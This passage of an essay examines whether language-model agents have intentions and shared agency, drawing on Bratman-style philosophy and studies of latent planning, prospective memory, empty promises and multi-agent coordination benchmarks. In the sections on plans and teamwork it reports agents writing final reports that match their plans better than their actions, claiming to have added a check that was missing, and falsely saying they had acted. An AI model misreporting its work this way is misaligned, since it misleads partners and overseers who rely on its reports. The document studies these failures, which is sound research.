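People coordinate through traces too. Someone who corrects a date in a Wikipedia article is responding to the text and needn't know who wrote it. The P2P Foundation wiki's page on stigmergy raises the question of whether "collaboration" is the right word for projects like this. A sceptic could go further and make the absurd claim that Sue and Jack, out on their walk, are each just adjusting to a moving obstacle. But if the sceptic's story can be told about any two people and is sometimes false, the fact that it can be told about A and B doesn't show that it is true of them.

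The sceptic can answer that we have evidence against the story in Sue and Jack's case. Jack waits when Sue stops to tie her shoe, and she protests if he wanders off. People also know from experience what it is like to do something with someone else. This answer is reasonable, but it changes the argument. The sceptic now claims that agents lack something Sue and Jack have, and supporting that claim takes evidence about agents, not just a preference for simple explanations.

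Bratman holds that a shared intention consists of individual states, so the sceptic also cannot refute him by showing that individual states explain everything A and B do. The sceptic has to show that these states concern only each agent's own task.

### Shared agency without shared intention

Asarnow disagrees with the common sceptical assumption that agents without a shared intention can only coordinate. Small children and some animals probably don't form plans that guide their later planning, so they lack intentions in Bratman's sense, but they may still be able to act together. To find out what this would take, Asarnow starts with the simplest creature and adds abilities one at a time.

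A creature may want the other creature to act as well, which Asarnow calls a "taste for sociality". It might then clear an obstacle from the other's path or coax it to carry on. If it can also have beliefs and desires about other minds, it can want both of them to act because each wants to, and want neither to do anything that conflicts with what the other most wants. Both can be openly aware of all this. To answer a possible objection that desires change easily, Asarnow finally gives the creature the ability to decide what to do now and stick to the decision for a short time.

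Two creatures with all these abilities could walk down Fifth Avenue together. They couldn't plan a party, but people who run into each other and walk a few blocks together don't plan anything either. Asarnow argues that if the people's short walk counts as shared agency, so does the creatures'. If this is right, then even if A and B have no lasting plans, a sceptic can't conclude from this that they merely coordinate. But to meet Asarnow's conditions, each would still have to want the other's part to succeed, and to succeed through the other's own decisions.

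Some philosophers treat control, or guidance, as central to action. In *Joint Guidance*, Mattei (2025) imagines two climbers who agree to lean back over a cliff on the count of three and descend together. At "three" both faint from fear, slump into the right position and descend in perfect time. Their shared intention led to the result they intended, but they didn't control what happened, so Mattei denies that they acted jointly.

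According to Mattei, the climbers lost a capacity for joint guidance, which requires each person to represent both people's tasks as parts of one activity. An experiment on reaction times provides some evidence that people do this. People press a left-hand key faster when the signal for it appears on the left, even if the signal's position is irrelevant to the task. The effect persists when two people share the task and each responds to only one of the signals, as if each also had the other's task in mind. Joint guidance also requires a sense of commitment, in which each person notices that the other is relying on them and keeps going partly for that reason.

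Mattei presents this account as a refinement of the intention view and doubts that artificial systems truly feel committed. The account therefore does not make it easier for AI agents to qualify as acting together. But both parts of joint guidance affect behaviour, so researchers could look for their effects in agents without first deciding whether agents feel anything.

### What would count against the sceptic

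If agents treat one another as part of the environment, as the sceptic claims, A should behave in much the same way whether it works with another agent, B, or with an ordinary program that produces the same files and reports. Researchers could test this by running the same job once with each and telling A truthfully which it is working with. If A warned B that its work had become pointless but didn't warn the program, and neither warning would help with A's own task, that would count against the sceptic. Even then, A might have learned from human writing to be polite to anything described as a teammate. Researchers could check this by making A give something up to send the warning, for example by limiting the number of steps it can take.

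Abrahamsson and colleagues suggest varying what an agent can know about its readers. If agents write in order to be read, they should save their results more often when told that another agent needs them, or add explanations they don't need themselves.

The sceptic's view would be harder to defend if agents kept helping each other after finishing their own tasks. Suppose that, under A's instructions, its job is finished once the server passes its tests, and A then finds that B has misread the date format. If A regularly took extra steps to help B fix such mistakes without being told to, the sceptic could still say that A was pursuing a further goal of its own, which was to make B's part work too. But having that goal is a large part of what Bratman means by intending that they do something together, so the sceptic would have conceded much of the point in dispute.

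## Whether language-model agents intend anything about the future

On the planning view, A and B can share an intention only if each has intentions of its own, and not just goals. Suppose that A, early in its work on the booking system, writes that it will add time zones to the dates once B has converted the old bookings. If this is a future-directed intention in Bratman's sense, it should affect what A does next, which gives four tests:

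- **It settles a question.** A should stop weighing whether to add time zones and take it as given in later steps.
- **It resists reconsideration.** A should keep to the plan when something merely distracts it, but drop the plan on learning that all the customers live in one time zone.
- **It prompts reasoning about means.** Without further instructions, A should find out where it can get each customer's time zone.
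- **It excludes incompatible plans.** A should reject ready-made date software that can't store time zones, even if it is faster.

The plan should also lead A to act once B has finished. A could write the sentence about time zones and still fail all of these tests.

### Four views of what an intention is

One approach infers intentions from behaviour. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent acts in order to cause an outcome if a different action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action were certain to cause the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose, for illustration, that the money is worth 10 to Bob and the garage 4. Burning the garage then gains him 6, and leaving it alone gains him 0. If he were certain to get the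 money anyway, leaving the garage alone would gain him 10, so he burns it in order to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to burn anyway, leaving the garage alone would still gain him 0. He therefore doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knows the fire will destroy it.

People often act for several reasons at once. Alice may give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to save tax, and no single benefit may be enough to explain the gift. The full definition therefore counts an outcome as intended if it belongs to a smallest set of outcomes that would make keeping the money just as good if they all happened anyway. This excludes side effects such as receiving the charity's newsletter.

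Researchers could apply this to A by telling it, truthfully, that another program will correct any wrong date before a customer sees it. If A then stopped checking B's half of the work, it had probably been checking for the customers' sake. If it kept checking, it may only have been following its instructions.

But Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts, and they distinguish this from intentions for the future. A behavioural test of this kind may also be too easy to pass. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe a sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle, but can't plan. The larva might pass the test if it stopped swimming wherever light was certain to reach it.

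A second approach looks for an internal state that guides action. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. The philosopher Iwan Williams discusses whether any of these representations resemble intentions rather than beliefs (*#26 Iwan Williams*, AITEC Philosophy Podcast). A belief that the server stores time zones is supposed to match the server, whereas an intention to add time zones is supposed to change it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that matching a model's internal states to intentions is too fragile unless it is anchored in behaviour. The two approaches work best together, since an internal state with no effect on A's later steps wouldn't be a plan.

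According to a third view, the model is playing a character. It has learned from human writing how a conscientious programmer talks and works, and it continues the text as such a programmer would. The plan to add time zones then belongs to the character, much as the plan to murder Duncan belongs to Macbeth and not to the actor playing him. Unlike the murder on stage, though, A's edits are real and change the server. If the model represents the character's plan and this representation determines which files A edits, the role-play can pass all four tests. The view gives a reason to expect A's plans to be less stable than a person's, because a change in the text could change the character.

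Finally, some philosophers deny that language models have the relevant intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have literal meaning only if the model has certain kinds of intentions, and that it can't plausibly have them. On this view, A's message about time zones has no literal meaning, although B's program may work better because of it. Even if this argument is correct, A could have states that function as plans, and whether it does is a question for experiments.

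### Planning inside the model

In the best-known experiment, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a carrot that ends in "grab it", and the model completed the rhyming couplet with a line that ends in "rabbit". They reported in 2025 that the model had activated its representation of "rabbit" before it began the second line. When they suppressed this representation, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted the representation of a different word, in a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time, often after changing the rest of the line to fit.

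Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning by two conditions. The model must have a representation that causes it to produce a particular word later, and that same representation must cause it to prepare for the word. Their simplest example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an" because "accountant" will follow. Of the five Qwen-3 models they examined internally, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), chose "an" reliably. Suppressing its representation of "accountant" made it less likely to get the article right. Choosing an article to fit a planned word is a very simple case of reasoning about means. In couplets, the larger models often settled on a rhyme in advance but did little to prepare for it.

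A researcher may be able to predict a future word from a model's internal state even if the model doesn't use that information, so a successful prediction doesn't show that the model planned the word. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple programs to predict the coming rhyme from a model's state at the line break, and these worked well for the larger models. They then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme to match, in up to 63% of attempts. The other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, kept relying on the last word of the first line. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that such a program may have learned to work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's state.

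The studies' findings differ on how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of both parts, choosing a word and preparing for it, in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. All these experiments require access to a model's internals, so most use models much weaker than the best current ones. Planning tends to increase with model size.

Choosing a rhyme is also quite unlike the decisions that A has to make. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) examines a more similar decision, and reports that models can commit to using a tool before the decision appears in their written reasoning. If so, A may have already decided before it writes the text in which it appears to weigh its options.

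Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) tested directly for intentions in Bratman's sense in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave a programming model lists of two to four small jobs, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They looked for a state that appears before the model starts a job, can lead to different code in different settings, and lasts until the job is done. In the main model they studied, 122 attention heads (components that fetch information from earlier text) carried such a state. Three tokens before the model began writing the code for a job, the researchers could use this state to describe the job correctly about 90% of the time. When they copied the state into a program in another language, the model usually did the same job there, with different code.

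The state also lasted while the model wrote the code, which was puzzling because this kind of model can't carry a state forward over so many tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model forms the goal again and again by rereading the task and comparing it with the code so far, then continues with whatever is missing. When they changed what these and some related heads read from the task, the model switched to a different job in about 94% of cases.

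A cook who checks the recipe before every step works in a similar way, and we would still say that she intends to make the dish. Sen Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no goal if a goal has to be a single state that lasts from decision to action. Bratman's account allows us to say that the cook has an intention, since he identifies an intention by what it does. But something has to keep the plan stable, and in the model's case much of that stability comes from the text. Sen Sharma and colleagues also note that models of this size don't reliably keep to a goal when they meet unexpected obstacles.

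Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested an agent running on GPT-OSS-20B that moves through a maze one step at a time and can always see the whole maze. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the exit in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, though it nearly always reached the exit. So the agent is good at finding means to its goal, and a useless object can distract it without making it give up that goal.

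### Remembering to act

An agent with a plan for the future must also remember to act on it at the right moment. Psychologists call this ability prospective memory, which differs from recalling the plan when asked. According to *TriggerBench* (2026), models can recall information almost perfectly from a text of 100,000 tokens, but they become much worse at acting on it unprompted when the occasion arises.

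Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, adapted a psychological test in which people play through an imaginary week. At each of 80 steps, the agent chooses an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and decides whether any earlier task is now due. It may have to take medicine at nine in the evening or book an appointment when a slot opens. Some tasks change or get cancelled, and some cues are in places the agent has to check, such as its email. The score is

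F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of tasks done at the right time, FP the number of actions taken when they were not due, and FN the number of due tasks missed. If ten tasks are due and an agent does eight of them on time but also acts twice when it shouldn't, it scores 16/20, or 80%.

Liu and Gabriel ran eight models with different kinds of help. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

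| Help | Average of eight models | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 72.5 | 42.0 |
| To-do list that the agent updates | 62.8 | 73.5 | 47.8 |
| Reminders to check for cues, which the agent can switch on | 65.1 | 79.1 | 71.9 |
| Automatic reminders every 30 minutes | 57.8 | 74.1 | 39.8 |
| Three specialist agents under a coordinator | 45.2 | 56.5 | 25.7 |

With optional reminders, the small Qwen model did nearly as well as GPT-5.4 did without help, while GPT-5.3-Codex did best with no help. Automatic reminders led to many actions at the wrong time. Whatever the form of help, the models on average did no more than half of the tasks that carried over to another day, and no more than half of those that had changed.

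These failures don't show that the models had no intentions. People forget to do things they intended to do, and Liu and Gabriel cite an estimate that such lapses make up about half of everyday forgetting. The results do show how much an agent's reliability can depend on the software around it.

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version of this software, which records each unfinished goal, the condition for acting on it, and whether the agent should act once or repeatedly. If a user asks an agent to share some slides after they are approved, the program may retrieve the request when revisions are discussed, but it should wait for the approval. It then removes the goal from its list so that the agent doesn't share the slides twice. With this program, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on PM-Bench rose from 52% to 76%, and Claude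 Haiku 4.5's from 46% to 73%. Simply retrieving relevant past text helped Haiku much less and led it to act at the wrong time more often.

Evidence from work with real users is less clear. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares what programming agents said they would do with logs of what they did. In 2,646 sessions in which the agent had stated a plan, it dropped an average of 27.7% of the steps. This need not be a failure to stick to intentions, because agents often plan before they have read the code, and a sensible planner changes course on learning more. Developers were no more likely to correct the agent's work later if it had departed further from its plan. The study sorted steps only into broad types, such as reading and writing files, so we can't tell from it which changes had a good reason.

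Agents that had strayed from their plans also tended to write final reports that matched the plan better than what they had done. A report like this could mislead a partner such as B into thinking that A had carried out its plan when A had dropped the time zones.

### Promises that nothing could carry out

Sometimes an agent promises to do something later although it won't be running then. A chatbot may write "I'll remind you tomorrow" when it runs only in response to a message from the user. *Empty Commitments* measured how often this happens, using 293 requests such as a reminder to pay the rent or a message when a test finishes. The researchers gave them to agents in five setups:

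1. no tools
2. basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator
3. basic tools and a scheduler
4. basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations
5. basic tools and a way to pass requests to human staff.

A response failed if it promised something impossible, claimed the agent had done something it hadn't, or promised something possible without using the required tool. Telling the user that the agent couldn't help was a failure only if the agent could have helped.

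In the most basic setup, the agents had no tools and no information about when they would run. Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses, making an impossible promise in 37.2% and falsely claiming to have acted in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a far more capable model, failed in 4.4%. It could not send a reminder either, but it usually said so or told users how to arrange one themselves.

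The gap is therefore in how often the models make promises they can't keep, rather than in how well they keep promises. People can't normally intend what they believe to be impossible, and GPT-6.1 Sol's answers are largely consistent with this limit. The smaller models' promises may reflect a misunderstanding of their own situation, or just the habit of answering as a helpful person would. Adding a few sentences to explain that the agent couldn't act between messages reduced the smaller models' failures to 25%. Ignorance probably accounts for many of the empty promises, but not for those the models made after reading the explanation.

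The exact figures depend on the requests and on the judge. The researchers wrote about half of the requests from templates, and the smaller models failed less often, at 26.2%, on commands that people had given to voice assistants. GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the responses, including its own. A comparison with human judgements suggests that the true failure rate for the smaller models could be as low as 31.5%, still far above 4.4%.

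With a scheduler, the smaller models' failure rate fell to 14.8%. In this setup, "I'll remind you at nine" can express a workable plan only if the agent also sets the reminder. The smaller models still made some promises without doing so, and telling them when they would run did not help.

### Within a task and after it

Within a single task, there is good evidence that current agents meet two of the four tests for having intentions. They find means to a goal without being told each step, and there is evidence that they settle on what to do before they do it. The evidence on resisting reconsideration is mixed, because agents can get distracted and we often don't know why they drop part of a plan. None of these experiments directly tests whether an agent rejects an attractive option because it conflicts with an existing plan. Researchers could test this by offering A the faster date software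 with and without its earlier plan in the context window.

A needs no special software to keep its promise to write to B before changing anything about dates, as long as the promise stays in its context, because A's own next edit serves as the cue. The plan to add time zones once B has finished is harder to carry out, because A may have stopped running by then and would need a message from B, a scheduler or a person to start it again.

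It therefore matters what we count as the agent. If A is only the model, it is at most weakly committed to anything beyond its current task. If A includes its to-do list and scheduler, it can have plans for next week in the functional sense that Bratman's account requires. Two copies of one model could then write the same promise to B, and only the copy with a scheduler might intend to keep it.

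## Whether AI agents fit their plans together, and how their teamwork fails

An agent that keeps to its plans may still be a poor partner, because acting together sometimes requires changing them. In Bratman's account, partners intend that their subplans mesh, and each adjusts to the other with the joint activity in view. For agents A and B, we should be able to observe this in at least three situations:

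- B decides to move the old bookings to a new table. A should revise any plan of its own that relies on the old one.
- B gets stuck on bookings that have no date. A should look for a way to help, if helping isn't too costly.
- A learns that the company will delete the old bookings next week. It should tell B, which is still converting them, as a joint persistent goal would require.

Working software is much weaker evidence that the agents fit their plans together. One capable agent may do most of the job, or a person may divide it so well that the agents never need to adjust to each other. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment, agents with no information about a partner solved problems that neither could solve alone. Agents that respond to each other at every step can also fail because the job is too hard.

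### Playing well and playing together

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on four cooperative games. In one, two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soups. GPT-4-turbo outscored programs trained specifically for this game in three of five kitchens. The models struggled at Hanabi, in which players see only their partner's cards and have to infer their own from the partner's hints. The models also answered 198 multiple-choice questions about situations in the games. They did best on questions about their surroundings, worse on what the partner intended or needed, and worst on choosing the best next move for the team, where some did worse than chance.

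These models are long out of date, but later work also finds that an agent can understand its partner but fail to act on that understanding. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, a 2026 paper, tests agents in a kitchen game where their partners may switch jobs, for example to washing up. Two kinds of agent predicted their partner's job almost equally well, but one more often failed to act on its prediction and more often took the job its partner was already doing.

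*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) measured individual skill and coordination separately. Its benchmark, ALEM, is a survival game in which a warrior, a forager and a miner explore, gather materials, make tools and fight. Some achievements require agents to act on the same target at the same moment, or one agent to start a job and another to finish it within a short time. At each step, an agent reads the rules, a description of its surroundings, its teammates' messages and its own notes, then chooses an action and can send a message.

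The researchers tested 13 models, each in teams of three copies. The table gives some scores at the hardest setting, as percentages of the maximum reward for each kind of achievement:

| Team | Ordinary achievements | Coordinated achievements |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Average of all 13 models | 5.6 | 6.9 |
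| Three of the researchers | 24.4 | 18.9 |

GPT-5.4 came second among the models on ordinary achievements, but a much smaller Gemma model scored more than twice as high as GPT-5.4 on coordination. Gemini came close to the human team, though the researchers played only one session at this setting and used 455 of the 10,000 available steps.

Removing messages cut Gemini's coordination score from 17.5 to 5.3 and Gemma 4 31B's from 8.8 to 3.8, but changed their scores on ordinary achievements much less. Gemini used 39% of its messages to propose a joint target and 36% to coordinate timing, compared with 31% and 22% for Gemma. These results are good evidence of responsiveness, because what one agent wrote affected what the others did.

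Trades and revivals in ALEM also give a rough measure of how much teammates helped each other. GPT-5.4's teams traded most, 48.9 times per run, but revived fallen teammates only 3.4 times. Gemini's teams traded 29.3 times and revived teammates 6.9 times. These counts don't show how willing the agents were to help, since revivals also depend on how often a teammate fell.

One can still explain ALEM's results without shared intention. By default, each agent that takes part in a coordinated achievement earns a bonus, so joining in may raise its own score. The agents also receive the coordination rules and cues about which targets need several agents. When Gemma 4 31B received only the rules of the game that ALEM builds on, it scored 0.7 on coordination instead of 8.8.

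All six mixed teams tested had lower coordination scores than the same three models averaged in teams made up of copies of one model. The mean drop was 3.3 percentage points, while ordinary achievements rose by 1.1 points on average. Some of the coordination among copies may therefore depend on shared habits, and not only on agents adjusting to what their partners say and do.

### Measuring synergy

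Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried to measure how agents' actions fit together without relying on whether the agents succeed. The key concept is synergy, information that several things provide jointly but not separately. Suppose a lamp is on whenever exactly one of two switches is up. If each switch is as likely to be up as down, we learn nothing about the lamp from the position of one switch, but we can tell whether it is on from the positions of both. Redundancy is the opposite, as when two thermometers in the same room show the same temperature.

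In Riedl's main experiment, ten agents each guessed a whole number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, see the other guesses or find out how many players there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 500 and everyone guesses 60. The total of 600 is too high, so everyone drops to 40, and the new total of 400 is too low. Agents that all react the same way can swing back and forth like this indefinitely. They do better if some keep their guesses while others change theirs.

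One of Riedl's measures is, in simplified notation:

S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

V is the group's error (the total minus the target), and X₁ to X₁₀ are the ten guesses, each relative to an equal share of the target. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. S is positive when the group's present error gives more information about its next error than the sum of what each guess gives separately. That sum counts information shared by several guesses more than once, so S can be negative even when there is some synergy.

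Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents had only the rules. In the second, they also had a personality and life story, and in the third, they were also told to think about what the others might do. S tended to be positive in all three conditions, but only about 3.5% of groups showed a significant result individually, so the evidence comes from pooling many groups.

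The agents settled into more distinct roles when they were instructed to think about others. The guesses of three agents, taken together, reliably helped to predict the group's next error only with this instruction. Yet the success rate did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with both did better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) interprets this to mean that agents need a common direction as well as complementary roles.

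Synergy doesn't count as evidence of shared intention, because it is too easy to achieve. Even the lamp and its switches have it, and Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated thought from it. But the experiment shows that a prompt can lead agents to take into account partners they can't see. Doing so doesn't always help, since agents running the reasoning model Qwen3 sometimes got stuck in endless loops as they tried to reconcile their own strategy with the group's feedback.

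Instructions can also make agents revise their positions more often. Kostka and Chudziak (2025), in *Towards Cognitive Synergy in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had GPT-4o agents discuss how a company should invest in three technologies. With no special instructions, no agent revised its position in response to the others. When the agents had to anticipate their colleagues' arguments, they made an average of one revision per conversation, and adding an agent that criticised the others raised the average to 1.75. This was a small case study, and another language model counted the revisions.

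### How agent teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified failures in seven popular systems where several agents work on one task. Expert annotators closely read 150 records of such work and developed categories from what they found. The result is a taxonomy called MAST, with 14 types of failure in three groups. The researchers then applied it to 1,642 records, using a language model as the annotator. Failures fell into the three groups as follows:

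- System design accounted for 44.2%. This includes agents that repeat finished steps or don't recognise when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents accounted for 32.3%. This includes withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification.
- Verification accounted for 23.5%. This includes stopping too early and checking the result badly or not at all.

Agents withholding information accounted for only 0.85% of failures, and agents ignoring each other's input for 1.9%. Many of these systems assign roles and fix the order of work in advance, which leaves agents fewer chances to ignore each other, so the low rates may not mean that agents pay attention to each other.

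*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) left more to the agents. In each of 652 programming tasks, two agents add different features to the same software. The features are compatible, but building them usually means changing overlapping code. Each agent works on its own copy and can't see the other's, though they can exchange messages at any time. When both have finished, a program merges their changes and tests both features. Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. In an experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30% with four.

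The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly improve success. In one case, two agents agreed which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use, so their plans meshed only on where to work.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find out why coordination had broken down. They classed 42% as failures of expectation, in which one agent clearly says what it is doing and the other carries on as if it weren't. In one example, an agent told its partner exactly where it would insert some code, and the partner worked as if that code wouldn't exist. Another 32% were failures of commitment. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing. The remaining 26% were failures of communication, such as when an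 agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer.

The expectation failures don't necessarily contradict MAST's low figure for ignored input, because the two studies count failures differently. Khatua and colleagues looked for the underlying cause of each coordination failure, while MAST covers every kind of failure and can record several in one attempt. CooperBench also gives agents overlapping work and keeps them from seeing each other's code, so ignoring a message does more damage.

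The common failures point to different missing conditions for acting together:

| Failure | Example with A and B | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld information | A finds bookings that have no date and doesn't tell B | An intention that B succeed with its part |
| Ignored input | B announces a new table, but A keeps using the old one | Mutual responsiveness |
| Duplicated work | A and B both convert the old bookings | Meshing subplans |
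| Broken promise | A changes the date format without writing to B | A stable plan to keep the promise |
| Unanswered question | B asks where to put the time zone, and A doesn't reply | Common knowledge of what they will do |
| Stopping too early | A stops when the server passes its tests, although customers still see wrong dates | An intention that they achieve the joint result |

A single failure rarely shows which condition is missing, or whether one is missing at all. A may keep using the old table because B's message came too late. On Gilbert's view, an agent that breaks its promise can still be jointly committed. The percentages are also rough. *MAESTRO* (2026) notes that failed attempts often end without an error message, and that language models used as judges may diagnose the same failure differently, even with the same information.

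### A missing time zone

Suppose again that A's user asks for a time zone in every date. A tells B that the server will send one from now on, and B replies that it will adapt its program. B changes the part that displays new bookings, but it is halfway through converting the old bookings, and it converts the rest without a time zone. The server and B's program each pass their own tests, and the two sets of changes merge without conflict. A week later, a customer abroad sees an old booking on the wrong day.

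Khatua and colleagues would probably call this an expectation failure, since A said clearly what it was doing and B took only part of it into account. Several causes could have produced the same finished code. B may never have aimed at anything beyond its own task, as the sceptic thinks. It may have intended that customers see the right dates but not realised that A's change affected old bookings. Or a context reset may have removed A's message before B reached the remaining bookings.

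What happens next is more informative. Suppose A receives the customer's complaint, and consider three possible responses:

- A checks that the server sends time zones correctly, reports that its own part works and closes the complaint.
- A corrects the old bookings itself without telling B, which is still converting bookings the wrong way.
- A tells B about the complaint. They work out which bookings are affected, agree that B will correct them, and decide to check old bookings whenever the format changes again.

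The first response fits an agent that cares only about its own task. In the second, A wants the joint result but bypasses B, and the mistake will return with the next batch. In the third, A and B treat the mistake as something to repair together. We'd expect this third response on Bratman's account, because an agent that intends the joint result by way of meshing subplans has a reason to fix those subplans when they fail to mesh.

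### Breakdown and repair

AI agents often fail to adjust to each other, but this doesn't show that they have no shared intention, because many people who share an intention fail in the same way. Two friends who intend to meet at a station, and intend that their plans mesh, can still wait at different entrances for an hour. If they then phone each other and agree on a new place, that is evidence that they intended to meet, whereas we may start to doubt it if each just goes home.

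Khatua and colleagues contrast their results with human teams, which they say usually get more done when they add members. However, they tested only AI agents, and programmers have long warned that adding people to a late project can make it later. CooperBench also can't show whether agents repair their mistakes together, because their work is merged after both have stopped, so neither learns of a failure. A follow-up could give both agents the failed tests and more time. If each then rechecked only its own feature, that would be better evidence against a shared intention than the original failure.

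Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, come closer to studying repair. Their agents discussed questions about subjects such as medicine, finance and ethics over several rounds. The researchers compared 3,211 discussions that ended with a wrong answer with 500 that ended with a right one. Mistakes were common in both, and 91.2% of the successful discussions contained at least one. The table shows how often certain problems occurred:

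| Problem | Successful discussions | Failed discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Failure to recover from a mistake | 37% | 94% |
| Agreement reached too early | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent misunderstanding of the question | 8% | 60% |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful groups differ from unsuccessful ones mainly in recovering from their mistakes. This is partly true by definition, since a group that ends with a wrong answer has left some mistake uncorrected. How the agents responded to disagreement is more telling. In the datasets for which the researchers report this, agents in a correct minority failed to change the group's answer about twice as often as they succeeded (13.5% of discussions versus 5.8%).

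The agents in these discussions respond to each other, but often in ways that don't help the group reach its goal, as when an agent gives up a correct answer because two others disagree. Mutual responsiveness in Bratman's sense would include asking the majority for its evidence. But agents that share the aim of finding the right answer may still defer to a majority because they think it is more likely to be right, as people do. The discussions are therefore better evidence that the agents judge poorly than that they lack a shared intention.

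Groups of seven agents failed about as often as groups of three. The larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority. Giving agents a way to look up evidence did reduce failures, from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions.

### Better instructions, models and software

Better instructions have closed only part of the gap. Khatua and colleagues got marginal improvements from better prompts. In one system that Cemri and colleagues studied, changes to the instructions and organisation raised the success rate by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points. Planning early also seems to help. In CooperBench, 29.4% of pairs had conflicting edits when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5% otherwise, though agents that plan early may also be better partners in other ways.

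Better models do not necessarily close this gap. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on three benchmarks that involve building a whole program from a description. Each team had a leader and three workers that could message each other freely. Across five models, including Claude Opus 4.8, single agents averaged 0.47 out of 1 and teams about 0.41. On one benchmark, Opus 4.8 scored much higher than the older Opus 4.6 when working alone (0.71 against 0.59) but hardly higher in a team (0.52 against 0.51). GLM-5.2, however, scored slightly higher in a team on that benchmark than alone.

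The researchers estimate that these teams used 27% of their tokens on exploring things again and 22% on redoing work because of incompatible decisions. Xue and colleagues therefore moved some of the coordination into the surrounding software. In their system, workers can't send each other ordinary messages. When a worker discovers something about a piece of code, it records the discovery, and the software shows it to other workers when they open that code. Workers also record what their parts of the program will provide to the other parts. The software checks the finished code against this agreement and rejects code that doesn't match. When a worker revises an agreement, the workers that depend on it can't finish until they have read the new version.

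Such a system could have caught part of A and B's time zone problem. When A recorded the new date format, the system would have required B to read it before finishing. But B would still have had to realise that the change also affected old bookings, since the system leaves each worker to adapt its own code.

With this system, the average score rose to 0.52, higher than a single agent's. Single agents still did best on easy tasks in the one set of runs that the researchers divided by difficulty. When a leader agent running Opus 4.8 could choose its team size, it assigned only one worker to 39 of 104 tasks.

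In runs with Opus 4.6 on those 104 tasks, the software found code that broke an agreement in 54% of tasks and notified workers of a revised agreement in 62%. So the agents' plans often diverged even with written agreements, and the system worked largely by catching this early.

Agents that rely on such software may still have a shared intention. People use calendars and checklists to coordinate their plans, and may do so because they intend to succeed together. But if an agent has to read a revised agreement before it can finish, the fact that it reads it is weak evidence of what it intends. It would be stronger evidence if agents rechecked an agreement when nothing required it, or set up such rules themselves, as the OpenAI agents did in July 2026 when they invented rules for holding and vetoing each other's actions.

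## Common knowledge between agents that exchange messages

When A writes to B that the server will now send a time zone, A doesn't know whether B has read the message. If B replies, A knows, but B can't tell whether its reply arrived. If A then confirms that it did, A doesn't know whether B has seen the confirmation. Common knowledge would leave no such doubt at any level, and both Bratman and Gilbert require it.

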